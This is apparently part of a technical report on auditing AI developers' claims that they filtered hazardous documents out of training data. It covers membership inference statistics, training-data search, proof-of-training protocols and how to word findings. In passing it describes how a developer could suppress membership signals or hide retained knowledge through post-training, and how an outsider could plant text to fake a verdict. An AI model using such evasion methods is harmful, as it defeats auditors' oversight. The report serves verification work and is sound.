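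With 100 identifiers per collection, Rossi and colleagues correctly detected every training subset they tested on three Pythia models and one OLMo model. The p-values were all 0.0031 or less, against a threshold of 0.01. For text the models had not trained on, the p-values ranged from 0.066 to 0.96, but those seven comparisons are too few to establish a false-positive rate. The strength of the signal also varied. On the largest Pythia model, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.718 for identifiers from GitHub, but no single score had an AUC above 0.51 for those from Stack Exchange, so detection there depended on the learned combination of scores.

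The generated strings must follow the real format exactly. When Rossi and colleagues generated strings that deviated from it, for example in letter case, the test produced false positives. They also point out that a large p-value is inconclusive, because the model may have trained on the identifiers without retaining enough to detect.

For hazardous documents, identifiers such as hashes work better as controls than as the main test. A paper on a pathogen may contain no hashes, and an identifier that appears on many pages can't show which page the model trained on. If the developer admits using a public code archive, the auditor can use identifiers from it to confirm that the scoring works at all, but still needs matched papers to estimate statistical power.

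Rossi and colleagues also made imitations by changing the numbers in school mathematics problems. After they fine-tuned a small model on the real problems, testing 50 of them was enough to give a p-value below 0.001. This method can't safely be applied to laboratory protocols, because the quantities in a protocol aren't arbitrary. A model that has learned enough biology could assign a higher probability to the real quantities without having been trained on the document.

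### Running the test

The auditor should mix the suspect documents, controls and non-members in random order, score them all in the same session, and hide the labels from whoever runs the queries until the scores are final. The auditor should also write down the statistics, the threshold and the number of pairs before the scores are final.

That list could be refined by dividing each document's reference-corrected score by its estimated standard error, as Banaei and colleagues did, which gives less weight to scores that rest on a few erratic tokens. With the twin as reference, this raised detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 3.8% to 8.8% and cut the number of pairs required for a collection from 13 to 7. It helped little with the published checkpoint as reference, and they added the analysis after fixing their protocol, so an auditor should confirm the gain on the controls before relying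 on it.

Naming individual documents requires a further safeguard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, compare each suspect with known unseen texts to obtain a p-value, then use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false identifications among the documents named. With the standard form of the procedure, 200 suspects and a limit of 5%, naming a single document requires a p-value of at most 0.00025, and so about 4,000 comparable non-members. Banaei and colleagues tried a similar screen on pools in which half the documents were members. It identified none of the 4,832 members using the ordinary reference-corrected score, and an average of 54 using the refined score, along with three non-members. The audit should therefore report the pooled result as its main finding.

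### Searching the training data

A direct search of the training data avoids all the countermeasures that weaken traces in the model. EleutherAI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, showed that an outsider can conduct such a search without reading the data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the procedure. The evaluator writes a query and tests it on mock data with the same structure as the real data. The developer reviews the code, runs it on the private data and checks the results before releasing them.

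In the demonstration, the evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents for three fairly harmless biological agents, using a keyword method that favours terms common in one document but rare elsewhere. The search flagged about 60 documents. Because EleutherAI knew which documents were relevant, it could measure precision (the share of returned documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that were returned).

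| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search for influenza missed 43% of the relevant documents, and about nine in ten of the results for RSV were irrelevant. Searches like these can show that a dataset contains some material on a subject, but not that it contains none. An auditor with a list of suspect documents can do better by searching for their exact wording, though this misses paraphrases and translations. The overlap search for the OLMo 2 experiment covered 8.3 tebibytes of training data and caught 156 candidates that Banaei and colleagues had hoped were new.

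The demonstration did not prove that the developer had run the query on the data it promised to search. This is the central problem in an adversarial audit, and both organisations left it to future work.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check whether a declared dataset produced a given model. The developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript of the training run to check. The transcript consists of the data, code, settings and saved checkpoints.

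1. The verifier hashes the dataset to obtain the random seed, which must match the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document would change both, so the developer can't easily invent another dataset that leads to the same model.
2. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the verifier samples about 1% of the declared documents. Models briefly overfit to what they have just seen, so the loss on these documents, relative to validation text, should be lowest at the checkpoint that follows.
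3. The verifier retrains any stretch that looks suspicious and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint.

The new checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. Most experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The protocol assumes that the developer fixed the seed and data order from the start and saved checkpoints regularly, and that the verifier will keep the data and weights secret. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance, and Choi and colleagues don't claim it is provably secure.

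The protocol is good at catching a developer that skipped declared data. Its main gap is that it can miss a modest amount of undeclared data, which is the case at issue here, because the verifier can't check the loss on documents it doesn't know about. An auditor of a filtering claim does have a list of documents to check. Scoring them at every checkpoint and looking for the jump in log-likelihood that Banaei and colleagues observed just after exposure would cover part of the gap, though nobody appears to have combined this test with the protocol.

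Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, go further by recording the training run as it happens. At each update, their software adds a signed entry to a chain of records, with fingerprints of the data and the model before and after. It also replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared computation produces the recorded result. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the software detected undeclared additions far more reliably than the method of Choi and colleagues. It added at most 19% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model.

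A verifier can ask whether a particular text was in the training data, but Liu and Sharma's protection against a developer falsely claiming to have withheld a text applies only when the verifier can also see that data. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a sealed program running on the developer's machines. If the software replays 1% of updates independently, a record with 500 false entries would pass less than 1% of the time, but one with 50 would pass about 60% of the time, so the auditor should set the sampling rate by the smallest collection that matters. The method can't be applied to a model already trained without it.

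With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer would not have to trust the verifier with secrets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request computations on the committed data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a narrower proof that a run of differentially private training clipped each gradient and added the declared noise. Liang and colleagues judge that proving a full training run remains prohibitively expensive for large language models.

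### Testing what the model knows

A developer that hides membership usually wants to keep the knowledge, so an auditor can also test for the knowledge directly. *Deep Ignorance* best measures how honest filtering affects that knowledge. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The model trained on unfiltered data scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, compared with 25% for guessing.

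Multiple-choice scores can be misleading, since choosing the longest answer scored 46% on that test. The researchers therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance. If a model does much better than chance in this format, in an area the developer says it filtered, the auditor has reason to look harder at the data.

A high score on a test of hazardous knowledge does not prove that a model was trained on hazardous data, because the knowledge can come from permitted sources. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measured this effect in models that predict the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins still gained 36% as much accuracy on viral proteins as the unfiltered models did, with a wide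 margin of error (13% to 60%). What they learned from other proteins evidently carried over. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether language models can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless data in practice. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering worked better on larger models, but warns that sufficiently capable ones might learn from the few samples that slip through. Frontier models usually have no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody knows what score honest filtering would have produced.

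The auditor should run these tests without search tools or reference texts, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when the relevant passage was in the prompt. A low score may also reflect post-training that suppresses knowledge the model still has. With access to the weights, the auditor can check for this by fine-tuning the model on harmless text. If hazardous knowledge returns, the model must have had it already. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid a post-training method designed to block hazardous knowledge, but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

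Fine-tuning on the hazardous material itself is much less informative, because a model that never saw the material before can learn it during the fine-tuning. The protein models recovered their lost performance on viral proteins with at most about $80 of computing time.

Questions about details that appear only in the suspect documents come closest to showing that a model was trained on them. A model can't work out a misprint or an arbitrary sample number in an obscure paper from general knowledge of biology, though it could have learned the detail from a later article that copied it. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the documents were absent from the training data, since a model can rarely recall a detail it saw only once.

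## Interpreting positive, negative and disputed results

A membership test gives a positive or negative verdict on whether the developer used a collection of documents. Bayes' rule determines how much that verdict should change anyone's mind, based on the test's false-positive rate, its power and the prior (how likely it was beforehand that the developer used the documents).

### What a verdict is worth

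Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% probability that the developer used the documents, and the test has a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%. In 1,000 such audits, the developer used the documents in 200, of which the test detects 160 and misses 40. In the other 800, the test wrongly flags 40 and clears 760. Of the 200 positive results, 160 are right, so a positive result raises the probability of use to 80%. Of the 800 negative results, 40 are wrong, so a negative result lowers the probability of use to 5%.

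The general formula for a negative result is

P(used | negative) = prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-positive rate)]

If an auditor starts with a 20% probability that the model was trained on the hazardous data, and the test has a 5% false positive rate and a power of only 10%, a negative result lowers that probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.76), or 19%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. A positive result raises it to only 33%, because 1,000 such tests would produce about 60 positives, of which only 20 would be correct.

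Now suppose there is an even chance that a developer who used the documents also suppressed the signal, so that the test flags the collection no more often than an unused one. The test's power is then 80% without suppression and 5% with it, or 42.5% on average. A negative result lowers the probability that the developer used the documents from 20% to about 13%.

| Power of the test | Probability of use after a negative result | After a positive result |
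|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 80%, with an even chance of suppression | 13% | 68% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% |

Running more tests does little to address possible suppression. If the auditor could rule suppression out, a second negative result on fresh documents would lower the probability that the collection was used from 5% to about 1%. With an even chance of suppression, the second result lowers it only from 13% to a little under 12%, and no number of further negative results can take it below 11%. The test can't be used to distinguish a suppressed collection, which was 10% likely at the start, from an unused one, which was 80% likely. To lower the probability further, the auditor needs evidence about suppression itself, such as the training code and logs.

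People will disagree about the prior, so the auditor should publish the test's power and false-positive rate and let readers use their own priors. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies the odds that the data was used by 80/5, or 16. A reader who started with a 5% probability of use (odds of 1 to 19) would end with odds of 16 to 19, or about 46%.

### Why unknown power is the central difficulty

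These calculations assume that the test's power is known, which is rarely true in an adversarial audit. The auditor can try to measure the false-positive rate on documents the model did not train on. But power depends on what the developer did with the suspect documents, so the auditor can measure it with control documents only if the developer treated them the same way.

A membership test's power is hard to predict even when the developer isn't hiding anything. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three published methods of detecting whether a model had trained on a dataset. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The split-sample procedure of Maini and colleagues did best on the simplest task, which used 2,000 documents from each of several parts of the Pile. On Pythia models of four sizes, it always detected training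 text from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and the European Parliament, but never from ordinary web pages. An auditor who had checked the procedure only on forum posts would have badly overestimated its power on web pages.

The reference model matters as much. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a test on 30 pairs had a power of about 98% with a retrained reference and 43% with the published checkpoint. If the prior probability that a model was trained on the tested data is 20%, a negative result would lower it to 0.5% with the retrained reference but only to 13% with the published checkpoint. An auditor of a closed model who doesn't know how good the reference is can't tell which figure is closer to the true probability. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can complement open records of training data but can't yet replace them.

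### Disputes over the false-positive rate

A developer faced with a positive result will probably challenge the false-positive rate first. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can bound this rate for a large commercial model, because that requires knowing how often models trained without the document would score as high. The auditor has only one model, its training data is secret, and training another without the document would cost too much.

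Auditors usually estimate a test's false-positive rate by scoring other documents that the model did not train on, but that rate can differ from the rate for the document in question. Zhang and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model not trained on document x gives it a loss of 0 or 1 with equal chance, depending on randomness in training, and gives every other unseen document a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag x half the time, but an auditor who checked the test on the other documents would report a false-positive rate of zero.

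This kind of bad luck matters much less for a collection of documents. Banaei and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 training runs that differed only in the order of the data. For documents that neither run trained on, the scores differed by 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. A single document's score can therefore shift by about a third of the membership effect by chance, but over a hundred documents these shifts nearly cancel out.

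Shifts that affect all the suspect documents together don't cancel out. According to a standard statistical table, a cut-off of 2.33 on the standardized scores used by Banaei and colleagues should flag only 1% of non-members. It flagged 48% of the documents they had held out, because training on similar papers had raised the scores of those documents too. The auditor should always take the threshold from matched non-members rather than from a textbook distribution.

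Zhang and colleagues raise a subtler problem with using unpublished drafts as non-members, as Maini and colleagues recommend. Publishing a text changes what other people write. If J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, the first book could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the published book from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about him.

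News reports and later papers repeat details from a published paper on a dangerous pathogen, so a model could learn those details without training on the paper itself. These texts contain nothing from an unpublished manuscript by the same laboratory, so comparing the paper with the manuscript could produce a false positive. A fairer comparison is with published papers that other texts discuss about as often and that the developer's records show were absent from the training data.

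Random choice is the best answer to the whole objection. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. A model that never trained on the article would give that number a lower loss than other numbers only by chance. The auditor ranks the real number among N possible ones by the model's loss and reports membership if it is among the best k. For any given model, at most k numbers can hold those places, so the false-positive rate is at most k/N, however odd the model is. Natural identifiers and coin flips made before training rely on the same logic. It is too late to add such a number to hazardous papers already in circulation without one.

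Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as proof that a document was in the training data. If a short prompt makes the model produce a long, distinctive passage from the document, chance is not a plausible explanation. However, extraction will rarely succeed for a document that appeared only once in the training data.

When neither is possible, the auditor has to defend the choice of non-members. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, prove that a test can have a valid false-positive rate, even with a small sample and scores that depend on one another, if the non-members are exchangeable with the suspect documents. Exchangeable means that shuffling the two groups would make no statistical difference if the developer used none of the documents. They also work out how much extra error a departure from this condition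 can cause. The dispute is then about the documents, which outsiders can examine, rather than the model, but the condition may still not hold. One of the four case studies compares books published by 2021 with books published in 2023, which plainly differ in more than membership.

A developer may also accuse the auditor of choosing the comparison to get a positive result. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that an accuser could deliberately supply held-out texts that differ from the suspect texts. The auditor can let the developer inspect the held-out texts before anyone sees a score, and can check for such a difference by running the same comparison on a model that was trained on neither set.

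### Disputes over near-duplicates

The developer may say that it trained on a near-duplicate of the document but not on the document itself. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took 200 news articles that had near-duplicates, as syndicated stories often do, and fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They set the test's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on models that had seen neither the article nor its near-duplicates.

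When the training data contained near-duplicates of an article but not the article itself, the test wrongly classified the article as a member 99.7% of the time. For articles without near-duplicates, the false-positive rate stayed close to the intended level. Near-duplicates that survived deduplication still produced false-positive rates above 90%. Rewritten versions that shared almost no wording with the original produced a much lower rate of 10%, against a target of 5%.

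A small share of absent documents with near-duplicates in the training data can make an audit unreliable. If the share is a tenth, and the test wrongly flags 99.7% of those documents and 1% of the other absent ones, the overall false-positive rate is about 11%. Fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace than a single exposure in pretraining, so the rate in a pretrained model would probably be lower.

When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold to allow for near-duplicates, the detection rate for members without near-duplicates fell from 34% to zero, which makes this fix impractical. Including the near-duplicates in the reference models' training data worked better, but only if the auditor knew of enough of them. With two of the eight included, the false-positive rate was still 19%, and it came close to the intended 5% only with four.

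The auditor's best response is to claim only that the model trained on at least one text in a family of similar texts. This was easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.98. Liu and colleagues therefore advise auditors to state whether a finding concerns an exact document or a family, and to give no verdict on the exact document unless they can rule out near-duplicates.

A positive result may come from a near-duplicate of the tested document rather than the document itself. This possibility greatly weakens a copyright claim but matters little to an auditor checking a developer's filtering claim. A weapons protocol is just as dangerous in a reposted copy with a different header, and a filter that removed one version should have removed the other. The possibility does matter to the auditor when the near-duplicate is a permitted text, such as a review that quotes the harmless parts of a paper. The developer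 can settle the question by producing that text from its training data.

### Disputes over planted text

A developer might also blame a positive result on text that somebody else planted. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) considers a case in which an outsider plants misleading text on the web and an honest developer collects it. The planted text is not a copy of the target document, even by a generous definition, but a membership test on a model trained on it classifies the target as a member. An author looking for grounds to sue could plant such text, as could a competitor who wanted to discredit a safety claim.

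In experiments by Mangaokar and colleagues, planted text reversed the verdicts of membership tests. For one set of documents that the model had not trained on, it lowered the p-value from dataset inference from 0.952 to below 0.001, which would look like overwhelming evidence of use. A different kind of planted text had the opposite effect on documents that the model had trained on. The researchers also prove that when planted text imitates real text well, a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its robustness to planted text. The test that uses a reference model, usually the most accurate, was often among the worst affected.

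The experiments gave the planter considerable advantages. Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned models rather than pretraining them, and they placed the misleading text directly in the training set. Even so, they needed several planted texts for each false positive. Someone trying to frame a developer over a collection of 300 papers would have to get a thousand or more such texts through the developer's crawling, filtering and deduplication, and nobody has shown that this works in pretraining.

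A developer that blames planted texts for a positive result is best placed to prove it, because those texts would be in its training data. The auditor should ask to see them, check when they first appeared online and see whether they account for most of the high-scoring documents. The auditor can also draw the suspect list at random from a larger collection and keep it secret until scoring begins, so that a planter can't know which documents to target. If the developer can't produce any planted text, planting remains possible but is unlikely if the collection is large.

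### Calibrating without hazardous samples

An auditor needs matched non-members to set a threshold, but the law may forbid holding them. Thaker and colleagues measured how much such a gap weakens membership tests on image classifiers by leaving one of 20 groups of photographs out of the auditor's data, then testing membership for that group. The standard test, based on reference models, detected 1.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, hardly better than chance.

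Quantile regression, a simpler method that uses no reference models, detected 3.8%. The auditor trains one small model to predict, from an item's content, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. Because this model learns from many kinds of item, it can give a reasonable estimate for a kind that was not in its training data. With ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, detection in the missing categories stayed at about 3.8% whether the auditor lacked 100 categories or 900. On text, the method detected up to six times as many members as reference models did, although the model under test sorted newsgroup posts by topic and did not generate language.

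Thaker and colleagues prove that the threshold carries over to unseen material if the small model's learned features linearly capture how that material differs from the rest. An auditor without hazardous samples can't check whether this condition holds. If the true false-positive rate on weapons papers were 20% instead of the intended 5%, the probability of use after a positive result would be 50%, not 80%, assuming 80% power and a 20% prior probability of use.

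An authorised holder, such as a government laboratory, can score the documents on its own premises and pass on only the scores. Its unpublished papers are almost certainly non-members, though they have the same weakness as unpublished drafts. The auditor can also measure the false-positive rate on permitted texts that come progressively closer to the forbidden subject, for instance general biology, then virology, then papers that the developer's filter flagged but cleared. If the rate climbs as the texts get closer, it may be higher still on the forbidden texts.

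### The judge, the prosecutor and the accused

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge et al., 2026) describes a dispute over training data as an exchange between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor presents a text, claims that the model was trained on it and offers a membership test as evidence. The developer wants to limit its liability and keep its data private, and may have changed the text before training in ways that keep its meaning. The judge has to decide without seeing the training data and must set a threshold above which a test score counts as proof.

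From this, Ertan and colleagues derive a requirement that they call robustness. Let A(x) be the test's score for a text x, and T(x) any version of x with the same meaning. The test is robust if, for some small margin ε,

|A(x) − A(T(x))| < ε

If a developer trained on a rewritten version of a text, a robust test would score the original almost as high as the rewrite, with a difference of less than ε. Any text whose score is at least ε from the threshold would then get the same verdict as its rewritten versions. In the experiments, rewriting the training text without changing its meaning substantially weakened existing membership tests, although some signal remained. The models stayed about as useful.

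Liu and colleagues are interested in whether a model was trained on an exact document, so they count it as an error when a score carries over from one version of a text to another. Ertan and colleagues are interested in the content, so they count it as an error when the score doesn't carry over. An auditor checking a filtering claim should want scores that carry over, because the claim is about content, but current tests don't provide this robustness. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't train on a rewritten version. Ertan and colleagues suggest scoring several rewordings of each suspect text and combining the results, but have not tried it.

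The model also implies that an auditor who brings the accusation shouldn't set the threshold. A regulator or another neutral party should approve it before the test. Unlike the judge in the model, though, a regulator may be able to see the training records. Ertan and colleagues point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case over training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's own admissions and considered no technical analysis of the AI model. A regulator that can demand training records should treat a positive test as a reason to do so.

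### Wording the findings

The auditor's report should give one of three findings. The figures in these examples are invented. The first is for a positive result:

> The auditors found evidence that the developer trained the model on this collection or on close copies of it. The 240 suspect documents scored higher than matched non-members by more than chance would explain (p = 0.002). When the auditors compared two groups of non-members in the same way, the test gave false positives at about the intended rate of 5%. The finding applies to the collection as a whole and does not show that the model trained on any particular document, or that the developer knew the documents were there.

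The caution about particular documents applies even with a nearly ideal reference model. When 5% or fewer of the candidates were members, Banaei and colleagues' screen for individual documents flagged no arXiv papers.

The second finding is for a negative result from a test that worked on the controls:

> The auditors found no evidence that the developer trained the model on this collection. Using 200 pairs of control documents, they estimated that the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a collection of this size. That figure holds only if the developer treated the suspect documents like the controls. The auditors inspected the training code and found no sign of different treatment, but could not rule it out. The test might not detect rewritten versions of the documents.

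The auditor should not summarize a negative result as "the model was not trained on the documents". A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that it was should lower that to 5% or less if the controls are representative, but only to about 13% if the reader thinks suppression was as likely as not.

The third finding is for a test that failed on the controls, or that had no suitable controls:

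> The negative result neither supports nor contradicts the developer's claim. The test did not reliably detect documents that the developer is known to have used, and it would have had only about a 13% chance of detecting the suspect collection if the developer had used it. A useful test would require a closer reference model, token probabilities or access to the training records.
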